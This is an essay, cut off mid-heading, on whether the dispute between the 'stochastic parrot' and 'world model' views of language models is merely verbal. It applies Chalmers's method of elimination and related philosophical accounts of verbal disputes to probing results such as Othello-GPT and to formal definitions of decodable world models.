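# Is the dispute over world models in language models merely verbal?

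## The two positions and what each says

For several years, researchers have argued over what goes on inside large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, when they produce text. One camp holds that the models contain "world models", internal representations of the things the text is about. The other holds that they only recombine patterns of words, and calls such a system a "stochastic parrot". A 2022 survey asked researchers in natural language processing whether some models trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, reports that the answers split almost evenly.

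A split like that could mean that half the field is wrong about a fact, or that the respondents took the word "understand" to mean different things. Philosophers call a dispute merely verbal when it arises entirely because the parties differ over what a word means, and which meaning they choose makes no difference to anything of interest. The parrot dispute may be at least partly verbal in this sense.

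### How a language model works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), for every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the example "To be or not to", after which a model might put most of its probability on "be". To write something longer, the program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the computation.

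During pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers run the network over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. They adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The penalty has no separate term for truth, grammar or the world, so whatever the network learns about these, it learns because doing so lowers the penalty.

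A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked solutions that people have written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores then guide the training. For mathematics and code, developers also use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is correct. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the two methods that use human examples and rankings change the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, rather than adding a separate filter. So "it just predicts the next token"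 is an accurate description of the pretraining objective but a poor summary of everything else. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from that objective that predicting tokens is all a model does.

The network processes each input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that input. These numbers are called activations, and much of the evidence about world models comes from them.

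The phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", but a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". To find out whether a network registers that the subject is plural, researchers can train a probe, a simple function (usually linear) that reads such a feature from the activations. If the probe works on sentences outside its own training set, the activations contain the information. That information may still be a by-product with no effect on the output, which is why Millière and Buckner call this kind of decoding merely correlational. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes as it would if the model did. In one study that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing the information about number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, as one would expect if the model had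 been relying on it.

### The parrot position

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Much of the paper is about biased and undocumented training data, the harm that fluent synthetic text can do, and what they saw as misdirected research effort. They define the phrase in a passage on why readers find meaning in machine text. A language model, they wrote, is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilistic information about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

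Drawing on an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, known for its octopus thought experiment, they argue that languages pair form with meaning and that the training data contain only form. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) repeats the working definitions of both terms. Form is marks on a page, pixels or bytes, or movements of the articulators, and meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and something external to language.

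The 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" discussed BERT and GPT-3. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, note that people now apply the phrase to models that differ substantially from those. Lin lists it among the slogans that became "folk theories" once people separated them from their original arguments. People now use the phrase for at least three different claims.

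The crudest is the memorization claim, that models store their training text and play it back. Millière and Buckner compare this picture to Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a gigantic table of all possible exchanges. Taken literally, the claim is false. Language models reproduce some passages word for word, but they also produce text that is not in their training data, and their capacity to memorize is limited. The 2021 authors do not seem to have had this claim in mind either. A forum post, *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, quotes one of them explaining that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text" and that they parrot smaller spans according to how probable these are. Some critics hold a softer version, "approximate retrieval" from a vast memorized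 store, which is harder to define precisely.

The surface-statistics claim is that regularities among tokens explain a model's output, even when that output is entirely new, and that the explanation involves no representation of what the tokens are about. Zimmerman and colleagues clearly state a version of it, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which holds that token co-occurrence, surface-level syntactic patterns and similar patterns can ultimately explain what a model does. To try to refute it, they described invented languages to five models in ordinary prose, gave no examples of the output they wanted, and chose rules that conflicted with the patterns of normal text. A system that relied only on familiar word patterns should have tended towards the wrong answers. Each model got 50 runs per rule. Performance varied greatly between models, but across three families of rules the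 outputs moved in the direction the instructions called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

That is decent evidence against the claim as Zimmerman and colleagues word it. But a determined sceptic can keep the slogan whatever the results by defining "pattern" broadly enough, as they more or less point out themselves. They write that there is no sharp boundary between surface patterns and abstract ones, and that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, nearly everything in their experiment is pattern matching.

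The no-meaning claim is that a system trained only on the form of language has no access to meaning or communicative intent. It is not a claim about copying or statistics. Bender still held this view in 2025. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary that rejects the view, quotes Bender and Hanna as saying that year that the models "only manipulate the form of language", with neither understanding nor communicative intent.

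Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a similar claim on different grounds. For Fenoglio, meaning and correctness belong to social practices in which participants make commitments, face challenges and bear the consequences when they turn out to be wrong, and language models take no part in these practices. Making a model more capable does not help, because it would still lack a position among people: "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Even perfect results for every model in the invented-language experiment would therefore have given Fenoglio no reason to revise the argument.

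### Why the three claims come apart

None of these three claims follows from another, so they are not one claim at three strengths. Consider an old-fashioned program that has counted, for every word in a corpus, which words come after it and how often. The memorization claim is false of this program, because it can generate sentences that nobody has written before, but the surface-statistics claim is true, because the word counts explain everything it does. Now imagine a dinner guest who speaks only in lines from Shakespeare and always finds an apt one. Every sentence is memorized, but the guest means something by each line and picks it for what it is about, so word statistics do not explain the choice.

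The no-meaning claim can also be true without the surface-statistics claim. If a network's activations tracked something outside the text, the surface-statistics claim would be false of that network, but the network would still fail Fenoglio's test because nobody can hold it to anything it has asserted.

Conversely, the surface-statistics claim implies the no-meaning claim only with an added premise about what meaning is, and that premise can't be established by measuring the network. Suppose word statistics explained everything a model writes. On Bender's definition, where meaning links words to something outside language, it is hard to see how the model could have any access to meaning. But Bender's slides grant that similarity of distribution is a clue to similarity of meaning, an idea from the linguists Harris and Firth in the 1950s. Someone who went further, and held that a word's meaning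 just is its pattern of use among other words, could accept the surface-statistics claim and reject the no-meaning claim.

The three claims also call for different evidence. Researchers check for memorization by searching the training data for the output, and they test the surface-statistics claim by running controlled experiments or looking at activations. The case for the no-meaning claim is mostly an argument about what meaning requires. A researcher who concludes from novel output that the model is not a parrot has therefore addressed only the memorization claim. Similarly, replying to a probing result by saying that the training data are only text defends the no-meaning claim, when the result was about surface statistics.

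Kempt and Lavie think the metaphor was apt for earlier models but that people should now drop it, because reasoning models can test and correct their own intermediate steps. They still deny that these models understand anything in the "philosophically demanding sense", which is very close to the no-meaning claim.

### The world-model position

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a strong form of the opposing view. In remarks that Mitchell quotes, he argues that a network trained to predict the next word accurately in many different texts is learning a world model, because "This text is actually a projection of the world". He says the network learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people, including their hopes and motivations. The reasoning is roughly that texts have causes, and a predictor with limited storage will do better by capturing what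 generated the text than by listing the text.

Many researchers who defend world models claim much less. Their favourite example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained only on transcripts of Othello moves. They could read the state of the board from the network's activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether the network exploits "superficial statistics" or maintains an internal representation of the board. That question does not involve communicative intent. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, similarly answer critics who hold that models only echo statistical patterns by pointing to the syntactic and semantic features that models represent internally. They add that this argument does not require the models to "really" understand anything.

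Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive what these models do, so memorization and table look-up cannot be the whole explanation. This does not by itself show that the models have a world model. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether the representations concern the wider world or only features of text. For example, a network that tracks the plural subject in "The keys to the cabinet" is tracking grammar, which does not show that it tracks keys.

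Proponents also disagree on what a world model is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as a representation or mapping of a world, "ideally a homomorphism", meaning a mapping that preserves structure. Mitchell collects three further definitions from the literature. One requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Another requires that they preserve the environment's causal structure as far as is necessary for the agent's tasks.

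The term "world model" is older than the dispute. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recount in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that, in psychology, Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, a world model is a component that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action, so that the program can plan. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that a network can be a world model in this sense without containing one in the sense they define.

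### Two slogans that can both be true

People often treat "it is a stochastic parrot" and "it has a world model" as contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* reports that the question at a public debate in which Bender took part was "Do LLMs really understand, or are they just mimicking training data?", as if settling one half would settle the other.

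A simple function can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and altering those activations changes its moves. Someone who accepts every such measurement can still hold, with Bender, that the network has no access to meaning and intends nothing by the moves it lists. Fenoglio takes nearly this position on language models in general, arguing that representation cannot supply normative standing, "which no architectural provision can confer", so a richer internal model would make no difference. Van Dijk and colleagues affirm the representations but do not insist on the understanding. These writers do not disagree about the evidence of what is inside the network.

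One difficulty with this reconciliation is that Bender and her co-authors made claims about more than meaning. Shortly before the definition, they denied that a language model's text is "grounded" in "any model of the world", in an intention to communicate, or in a picture of what the reader is thinking. Taken literally, that is an explicit denial of world models.

The meaning of their denial depends on the word "grounded". The reason they gave is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so. This is a reason to doubt communicative intent, but it has no bearing on whether one can read a board position from the activations of a network trained only on lists of moves. Perhaps, then, they meant a model of the world that a speaker draws on to tell somebody something. If so, the probing results do not refute their denial. If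 they meant any internal state that corresponds to the world, they made an empirical claim that their argument does not support and that experiments can refute. The surrounding paragraphs are all about speakers who share common ground, which favours the first, milder reading, though the sentence itself allows either.

Many people who use the phrase "stochastic parrot" today mean something stronger. Zimmerman and colleagues test the surface-statistics claim because they think people often take the phrase to imply it. That claim conflicts with Sutskever's, because if a network's output depends on a representation of what the text is about, regularities among tokens do not fully explain that output. At least part of the dispute is therefore factual, and rewording cannot resolve it. But the same two slogans also cover pairs of views that are compatible, and a listener often cannot tell which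 pair a speaker means.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg report "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about", and they blame researchers' informal and differing uses of key terms. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also finds no universally accepted definition of a world model, though it treats the ambiguity as more than a matter of terminology. One group may call a video generator a world model because its footage looks realistic, even if it cannot predict the effect of an action, while another may dismiss a small model that plans well as too narrow to count.

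Millière and Buckner give a similar warning about "reasoning" and "understanding". Authors in different disciplines use these words differently, and without clarification "we risk talking past one another". They think vocabulary is only part of the problem. Researchers also bring assumptions about meaning and representation that they seldom state, and those assumptions determine which evidence they count as relevant. Two people could therefore agree on every probe result and still disagree about whether the results are relevant.

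## What makes a dispute merely verbal

The philosopher William James once came back from a walk in the mountains to find his fellow campers arguing about an imaginary squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man on the far side runs round the tree to see it, but it moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. The campers disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. In James's own account, which Cohnitz and Marques (2013) quote in *Disagreements*, everyone had taken a side and the group was evenly split.

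James told the campers that it depended on what they meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round. If they meant being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. "Make the distinction," James said, "and there is no occasion for any farther dispute." None of the campers had been wrong about where the man or the squirrel was.

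### Chalmers's definition

It is hard to say what makes the campers' quarrel verbal. Later writers often return to the account David Chalmers gives in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. Chalmers starts with the obvious suggestion that the two sides use the same sentence to express different propositions. One side asserts its proposition, the other denies a different one, and both would accept that the asserted proposition is true and the denied one false. Chalmers calls such a dispute narrowly verbal.

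He thinks this leaves out too much, because people often intend their words to mean whatever other speakers mean by them. In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) borrows an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, whose first language is German, replies that there are far fewer. The German word "Billion" means 10¹², and Guido assumes that the English word does too. Both are speaking English and intend the standard meaning, so their statements contradict each other, and Guido's is false. Their dispute is therefore not narrowly verbal, but it is as pointless as the one about the squirrel, because they agree about how many people there are.

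Chalmers therefore gives a broader definition. A dispute over a sentence S is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S and the dispute over S arises "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. When he writes "verbal" without a qualifier, he means broadly verbal.

The most difficult part of the definition is the phrase "in virtue of". Chalmers means that the disagreement about the word must explain the disagreement about the sentence, in a sense that goes beyond ordinary causation. Suppose two colleagues argue over the meaning of a word, come to dislike each other, and then contradict each other about everything. Their disagreement over the word caused all the later disputes but did not make them verbal.

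Cohnitz objects that the definition credits every speaker with at least tacit beliefs about what words mean, though young children use words well before they have the concepts for such beliefs. Chalmers has a rougher version that avoids this objection. On that version, a dispute over S is verbal if the parties, being reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed on the meaning of T. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of slides on the same material, Chalmers contrasts the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet, which would end once the parties agreed on what "planet" means, with the dispute over whether Oswald killed Kennedy, which could continue even if they agreed on what "killed" means.

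A dispute is partly verbal if the disagreement over the word explains only part of it. One party takes S to mean p and the other takes it to mean q, but they also disagree about whether p is true, whether q is true, or both.

A verbal dispute is merely verbal only if nothing of interest depends on how the disputed word is used. Whether an act counts as torture may be a verbal question that a philosopher could resolve by distinguishing two senses of "torture", but the answer can change how people regard the act and what they do about it. Much also depends on a word's use when people argue over how they ought to use it, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation.

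### Whose dispute is it?

Chalmers insists that no sentence is verbal or factual in itself. Two people who agree on how the squirrel moved can have a verbal dispute over "The man goes round the squirrel". Two others can have a factual dispute over the same sentence if they agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse.

Chalmers also quotes *Moby-Dick*, where Ishmael calls the whale a fish and then lists its lungs and warm blood among the ways it differs from other fish. Ishmael knows everything relevant that the biologist Linnaeus knows, and they differ only over how to use "fish". By contrast, a child who calls a whale a fish because she thinks it has gills is wrong about whales.

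So whether "Othello-GPT has a world model" is a verbal question depends on what each of the two people disputing it already believes about the network. The answer may well differ from one pair of researchers to the next.

Agreement can be merely verbal too. Suppose Guido, who uses "billion" to mean a million million, believed that seven million million people live on Earth. He and Fozzy would both accept "About seven billion people live on Earth", though their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Two researchers who both say that a language model has a world model could likewise agree only in words, if one means that a probe can read a board position and the other means that the model can plan. They are less likely to notice this than two people who disagree, because neither has a reason to ask what the other means.

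### The method of elimination

James resolved his case by spelling out two meanings. That is often impossible, because people can use a word competently without being able to define it, as Ishmael presumably could not have defined "fish". Chalmers proposes a test that does not need definitions, the method of elimination. For a dispute over a sentence S that may be verbal with respect to a term T, it has three steps:

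1. Bar the use of T, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence S′ in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties disagree, where that disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute is not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by, and the parties can argue about S′ instead. If there is none, the dispute is wholly verbal, apart from one kind of exception.

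Roughly, the disagreement over S′ is part of the dispute over S if the parties would agree that S is true once they agreed that S′ is true, and would agree that S is false once they agreed that S′ is false. People who disagree about Oswald can still disagree about who fired the rifle when the word "killed" is barred. People who argue about Pluto agree about its size and orbit, so they usually have nothing left to disagree about once "planet" is barred. They might still disagree over whether astronomers should choose their terms for scientific usefulness, but Chalmers does not count this as part of the dispute, because settling it would change their verdict on Pluto only by changing how they use the word "planet".

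If S′ contains a suspicious word, the parties bar that word as well and repeat the procedure. Chalmers accepts that the test isn't mechanical, since people must already be able to recognise clear cases of verbal and factual disagreement to judge the unclear ones. Even when the original dispute was wholly verbal, the test can turn up a factual dispute close to it. He doesn't think this matters much in practice, because the parties end up arguing about something real.

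Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, had already recommended almost the same thing in a 2008 essay, "Taboo Your Words", named after a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Once they stop using the word "sound", one talks about acoustic vibrations and the other about auditory experiences, and they turn out to expect exactly the same things to happen. Yudkowsky's rule is stricter in one respect, because he warns against replacing the old label with a new one and tells people to describe the internal mechanisms and what they could observe.

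### Free will, with two possible outcomes

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers calls his special version of the method the subscript gambit. The parties stop using the term "X" and introduce a numbered term for each side's definition. They then look for disagreements they can state in the numbered terms.

His main example is free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists say people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Suppose the compatibilist defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and the incompatibilist defines it as being the ultimate origin of one's choices. Call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. Both can accept that determinism is compatible with freedom₁ but not with freedom₂, so they no longer disagree about whether freedom is compatible with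 determinism.

They may still disagree. The incompatibilist might hold that moral responsibility requires freedom₂, so that nobody in a deterministic world would be responsible for anything, while the compatibilist holds that freedom₁ is enough. They can state this disagreement without the word "free", and it affects questions such as whether anyone deserves to be punished, so in this case the original dispute was not merely verbal. A careful referee would then bar "moral responsibility" too, in case the parties mean different things by it.

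Suppose instead that both of them think freedom₁ brings a limited kind of responsibility, enough to justify praise and blame but not retributive punishment, which would require freedom₂. They also agree that freedom₁ has some value and that freedom₂, if anyone had it, would have more. They then disagree only about which of the two should be called "free will", so their dispute is merely verbal.

Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson disagree about moral responsibility itself, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may largely agree about responsibility and differ over the term "free will", even though one accepts free will and the other rejects it. The claim that "the free will debate is just semantics" is therefore likely to be right about some pairs of philosophers and wrong about others.

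### "But which one is it really?"

People who have gone through this exercise often feel it missed the point. They say they agree on everything about X₁ and X₂ but still disagree about whether X is X₁ or X₂.

Chalmers tests this complaint on physicalism. Some philosophers define physicalism as the thesis that everything supervenes on the properties in a completed physics, meaning that nothing could differ without some difference in those properties. Others add that those properties must not be mental. Suppose two philosophers agree about which of these theses are true, which one matters more and what each would explain, but one of them insists that only the version with the added condition is *really* physicalism.

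Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this could mean. It might be a claim about how philosophers use the word, which a linguist or historian could investigate, or about the concept in people's heads, which psychologists could study. Once the two philosophers have settled those questions too, he sees nothing important left to settle.

The objector can appeal to externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. On that view, "Physicalism is physicalism₁" may have a definite truth value that neither philosopher knows, and the objector can argue that it is better to know a truth than not to. Chalmers grants that there may be such a truth but denies that it is interesting in itself. Someone who knows that the man goes round the squirrel in the compass sense, and not in the front-and-back sense, already knows the important facts about the man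 and the squirrel, and at most doesn't know how to report one of them in English.

He considers a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The prize gives the campers a reason to care about the answer, but they can settle who gets the money by finding out how English speakers use "go round". A dispute about the exact position of a single particle is also normally pointless, and it too could come to matter, for instance if the path of an asteroid depended on it, but research into usage wouldn't settle it.

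This seems right for a word like "physicalism", but the reply assumes that the parties already agree on what each candidate explains and why anyone should care about it, not just on a list of measurements. People who say "that isn't really X" often haven't agreed on those things, and they may be making a clumsy claim about what X₁ cannot do. Chalmers in effect advises them to make that claim directly. On his approach, one should list the jobs one wants belief to do and find out which states can do them, instead of asking what belief really is. For a language model, that would mean asking which internal states account for which abilities, and leaving open which of them counts as a "world model". Some philosophers would reject this advice because they think that certain meanings are privileged whatever anyone's purposes are.

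### Where the words run out

The method has one exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only predicate were "tall", people barred from using that word could not state their disagreements about height, even though those disagreements would be real.

English has more predicates than that, but Chalmers thinks something similar happens with a few of its words. Suppose a Kantian thinks right acts are those that conform to certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks they are those with the best consequences. If the referee bars "right", the two can still disagree about which acts people *ought* to perform. But "ought" is nearly a synonym, so the referee bars that too. Once the referee has barred all the moral words, they may agree on every remaining fact about an act, including whom it hurts and which promises it breaks. Applied blindly, the method would then classify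 their dispute as verbal, which seems wrong.

Consciousness is another of his examples. Two people might agree on everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether the mouse is conscious. Without the word "conscious", they could restate their disagreement only in closely related terms, such as whether the mouse has experiences or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse.

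Chalmers says disputes like these have reached bedrock. A bedrock concept is one so basic that nobody can clarify a substantive dispute about it in more basic terms. His candidates include consciousness, some kinds of "ought", some logical and mathematical concepts, natural law, possibility and, more hesitantly, explanation. The paper also lists spatial and temporal concepts, though in the slides he says he would leave them out.

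Anyone losing an argument could declare the disputed word to be bedrock, but Chalmers says this is only rarely justified. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether it is a "car", they are arguing about a word. But he has no reliable way to tell which concepts are bedrock, and philosophers disagree about some of the most important ones. Daniel Dennett held that once researchers have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and think about its own states, no real question about its consciousness remains. Chalmers thinks one does. The method of elimination can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whether the method leaves anything out.

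Yudkowsky's stricter rule doesn't obviously allow for bedrock disputes. If people must restate everything as observations and mechanisms, two people who agree on all of those for the mouse have nothing left to disagree about.

The term "world model" is very unlikely to be bedrock. Researchers coined it for technical purposes, and they can still discuss activations, probes, interventions and predictions without it. "Explanation" may be harder to do without. The surface-statistics claim is about what explains a model's output, and two people could agree on every measurement of a network while disagreeing about which facts explain its behaviour.

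### Hirsch's imaginary communities

Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, has a different test. An acquaintance of his maintained that a drinking glass is a kind of cup, which Hirsch denied. To decide whether their dispute is verbal, he imagines a community like ours except that everyone talks about cups as she does, and asks how a sensible interpreter would understand its language. The interpreter would far more plausibly take "cup" to apply to any vessel made for drinking than to have its ordinary English meaning, which would make these people constantly wrong about the objects in front of them. What she says is therefore true in that community's language, and what Hirsch says is likewise true in the language of a community that talks as he does. The dispute is verbal because each side speaks the truth in its own imagined language, and the only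 open question is which of these languages is plain English.

The test relies on the principle of charity, under which interpreters should prefer, other things being equal, a reading that makes most of what a community says true or at least reasonable. Too much charity would make every dispute verbal, so Hirsch also considers which claims people would withdraw given more evidence. A friend of his believed that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. A community that shared this belief would give it up after a few experiments, so an interpreter should conclude that they had been wrong about physics, not that they spoke a different language. Hirsch thinks most disputes are substantive in this way, including those over extraterrestrial life and unproved conjectures in mathematics.

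Hirsch and Chalmers agree about the glass and the ball, but they disagree about errors that a speaker would correct on reflection. Hirsch imagines a student who sees no difference between doing something by accident and doing it by mistake, and who would take this back after hearing some well-chosen examples. He calls this a substantive error about concepts. In Chalmers's very similar case, someone calls every false statement a lie but would stop on reflection. Chalmers classifies a dispute with this person as broadly verbal, because the two parties agree about what the supposed liar said and believed.

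The two tests differ more seriously over consciousness. If two thoughtful communities are equally well informed about flies, but one says flies are conscious and the other says only humans are, a charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious" and that their dispute is therefore verbal. Chalmers answers that if consciousness is a bedrock concept, both communities may have the same concept, in which case one of them is wrong. He argues that charity is a poor guide here because people can share a bedrock concept and still make large mistakes with it.

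Hirsch does not think every dispute in metaphysics is verbal. *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* gives the example of numbers. Philosophers who deny that numbers exist cannot easily translate their opponents' claims into sentences they could accept as true, so the dispute is not verbal by Hirsch's test.

### Jenkins, Cohnitz and deep disagreement

In "Merely Verbal Disputes" (2014), Carrie Jenkins defines a merely verbal dispute by what the parties disagree about rather than by how they might resolve it. As Cohnitz and Marques report her definition, two people have a merely verbal dispute when they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, but do not disagree about its subject matter and only seem to because they use some part of language differently.

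The sincerity requirement excludes actors who perform a quarrel on stage. Cohnitz thinks that Chalmers's rougher, counterfactual version would wrongly include them, since the actors already agree about the facts. Jenkins also denies that people must be able to resolve a verbal dispute by moving to neutral words, because they may lack the words or be too stubborn to use them. When two people lack neutral words, Jenkins can call their dispute verbal simply because they agree about the subject matter, while Chalmers needs some independent reason to do so.

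Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that it can be hard to say what the subject matter of a dispute is. In Miller's example, Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan insists that it was 69.8%. Aidan is talking about the Alaskan primary and Evan about the Hawaiian one, and both figures are correct. The dispute is plainly verbal, but we can see this only if we know which election each speaker has in mind, and Jenkins gives no general way to find out. Miller would look instead at the common ground, the propositions that both speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation. Aidan and Evan both accept that Sanders won 79.6% in Alaska and 69.8% in Hawaii, but neither notices that the other has just stated one of these results.

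Showing that two people are talking past each other does not show that their question was empty. Cohnitz and Marques attribute this point to Balcerak Jackson. In his own example, Fozzy and Guido talk past each other about the size of the world's population, which is still a good question. *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, a 2022 thesis, separates "talking past each other" from "not really disagreeing" and argues that either can occur without the other. It also argues that philosophers' dispute about what verbal disputes are is verbal in both ways.

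Cohnitz's main complaint about Chalmers is that if bedrock concepts are exempt, hardly any philosophical dispute could turn out to be verbal, because philosophical disputes tend to involve the most basic concepts. He takes up Chalmers's example of humans and Martians looking at a table with two apples on it. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they regard the pair of apples as a further object. They could settle the matter by introducing the terms "h-object" and "m-object" and agreeing that the table holds two h-objects and three m-objects. But if each species has its own primitive concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's, the humans will go on insisting that there are *really* only two objects, and new terms won't resolve the dispute.

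Cohnitz argues that this dispute would count as substantive by Chalmers's method, but he thinks the humans and the Martians are still just talking past each other. He calls their dispute a deep conceptual disagreement. The two sides mean different things by a word, in the sense that they would apply it differently in some possible situations however long they reflected, but they lack the concepts to distinguish the two meanings. In a shallow conceptual disagreement, both sides can grasp both meanings, so the disagreement disappears once somebody distinguishes them. Cohnitz counts only disputes that come from shallow disagreements as merely verbal, because he thinks a merely verbal dispute should be easy to resolve.

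The category of deep conceptual disagreement is useful but hard to apply, because to the people having it, such a disagreement looks just like a substantive dispute about a bedrock concept. Cohnitz concedes that people cannot tell from his definitions which of the two they are in, and that philosophers who favour the conceptual diagnosis need separate evidence for it.

These differences hardly matter for the term "world model", since the parties can bar it and still have plenty of other words for stating any disagreement that remains. They matter more for "understanding". Suppose two people agree on every measurement of a language model and on everything it will ever do, but disagree about whether it understands what it writes. Hirsch would call the dispute verbal if each person could interpret a community that talked like the other person as speaking the truth. Cohnitz would ask whether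 the two could even grasp each other's concept. Chalmers would ask whether either uses "understand" to mean something that involves consciousness, because then the dispute might be real even though neither could state it in other words.

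## World models as information that can be read from the network

To apply Chalmers's subscript gambit to "world model", we take the term's definitions one at a time. The weakest in serious use is a decodable world model, which a network has if a simple function can recover the state of some part of the world from the network's activations.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give an exact version and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image, and this step is the observation function, α. The images make up the input space X. A network f converts each image into commands for the motors, which make up the output space Y. Now cut the network at one of its layers. The first part, f₁, computes the activations Z from the image, and the second part, f₂, computes the commands from the activations, so f = f₂ ∘ f₁. (The small circle means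 that the function on the right goes first.)

Let M be a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. Someone could get from the room to the plan with a tape measure, which amounts to a function φ₁ from W to M. Or they could take the camera image, run it through the first part of the network and apply a readout function g to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same answer:

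φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Real networks rarely satisfy this condition exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept a good approximation, without specifying how good it must be. They also leave out actions, so the robot's network can satisfy the condition even if nothing in it predicts where the robot will be after a left turn.

### Why the readout has to be simple

If g could be any function, the definition would rule out very little. The photograph already contains enough information to work out where the robot is. If f₁ only scrambled the pixels reversibly, a sufficiently elaborate g could itself unscramble them and find the robot. The equation would hold, but we would have learned only that f₁ had not destroyed the information.

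So researchers have to choose g from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. These are usually linear functions, where each coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The modelling function φ₁ must also be simple, or at least understandable to a person, because otherwise researchers could pick any g and define M as its output.

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) arrive at a similar requirement from statistics. They define learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, up to a transformation from some agreed simple set. An older theorem shows that many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so fit alone can't identify the true ones. They therefore assume that networks favour solutions of low complexity, and prove that a network with this bias recovers the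 true variables under fairly mild conditions, given enough different tasks.

Choosing which kinds of readout to allow is partly choosing what "world model" means. One researcher might allow only linear readouts while another allows a small extra network, and they could disagree about whether a model "has a world model" while agreeing about every activation in it. They can end that disagreement by saying instead whether the information is "linearly decodable".

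### "Learned" and "emergent"

Even with a simple g, the equation can hold for boring reasons. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add two conditions to exclude them.

On this definition, a world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads M straight from the input X. Suppose a network receives a list of tic-tac-toe moves. A probe will easily find the board in its activations, but this doesn't count as a learned world model, because the board is just as easy to read from the list. A mark stays where a player puts it, so a square holds a cross if it appears among the first player's moves, and that is a linear function of the input. In Othello, however, a move can flip the opponent's discs, so the colour of a disc depends on how later moves interacted, and a weighted sum of the moves won't reliably give it.

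They call a world model "emergent" if no equally simple function reads M from the output Y. When engineers train a network to report whether a review is favourable, it is no surprise to find that information in the activations. It was more interesting when researchers in 2017 trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. ("Emergent" here has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.)

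Neither condition requires the network to use the information, which takes an intervention to establish.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

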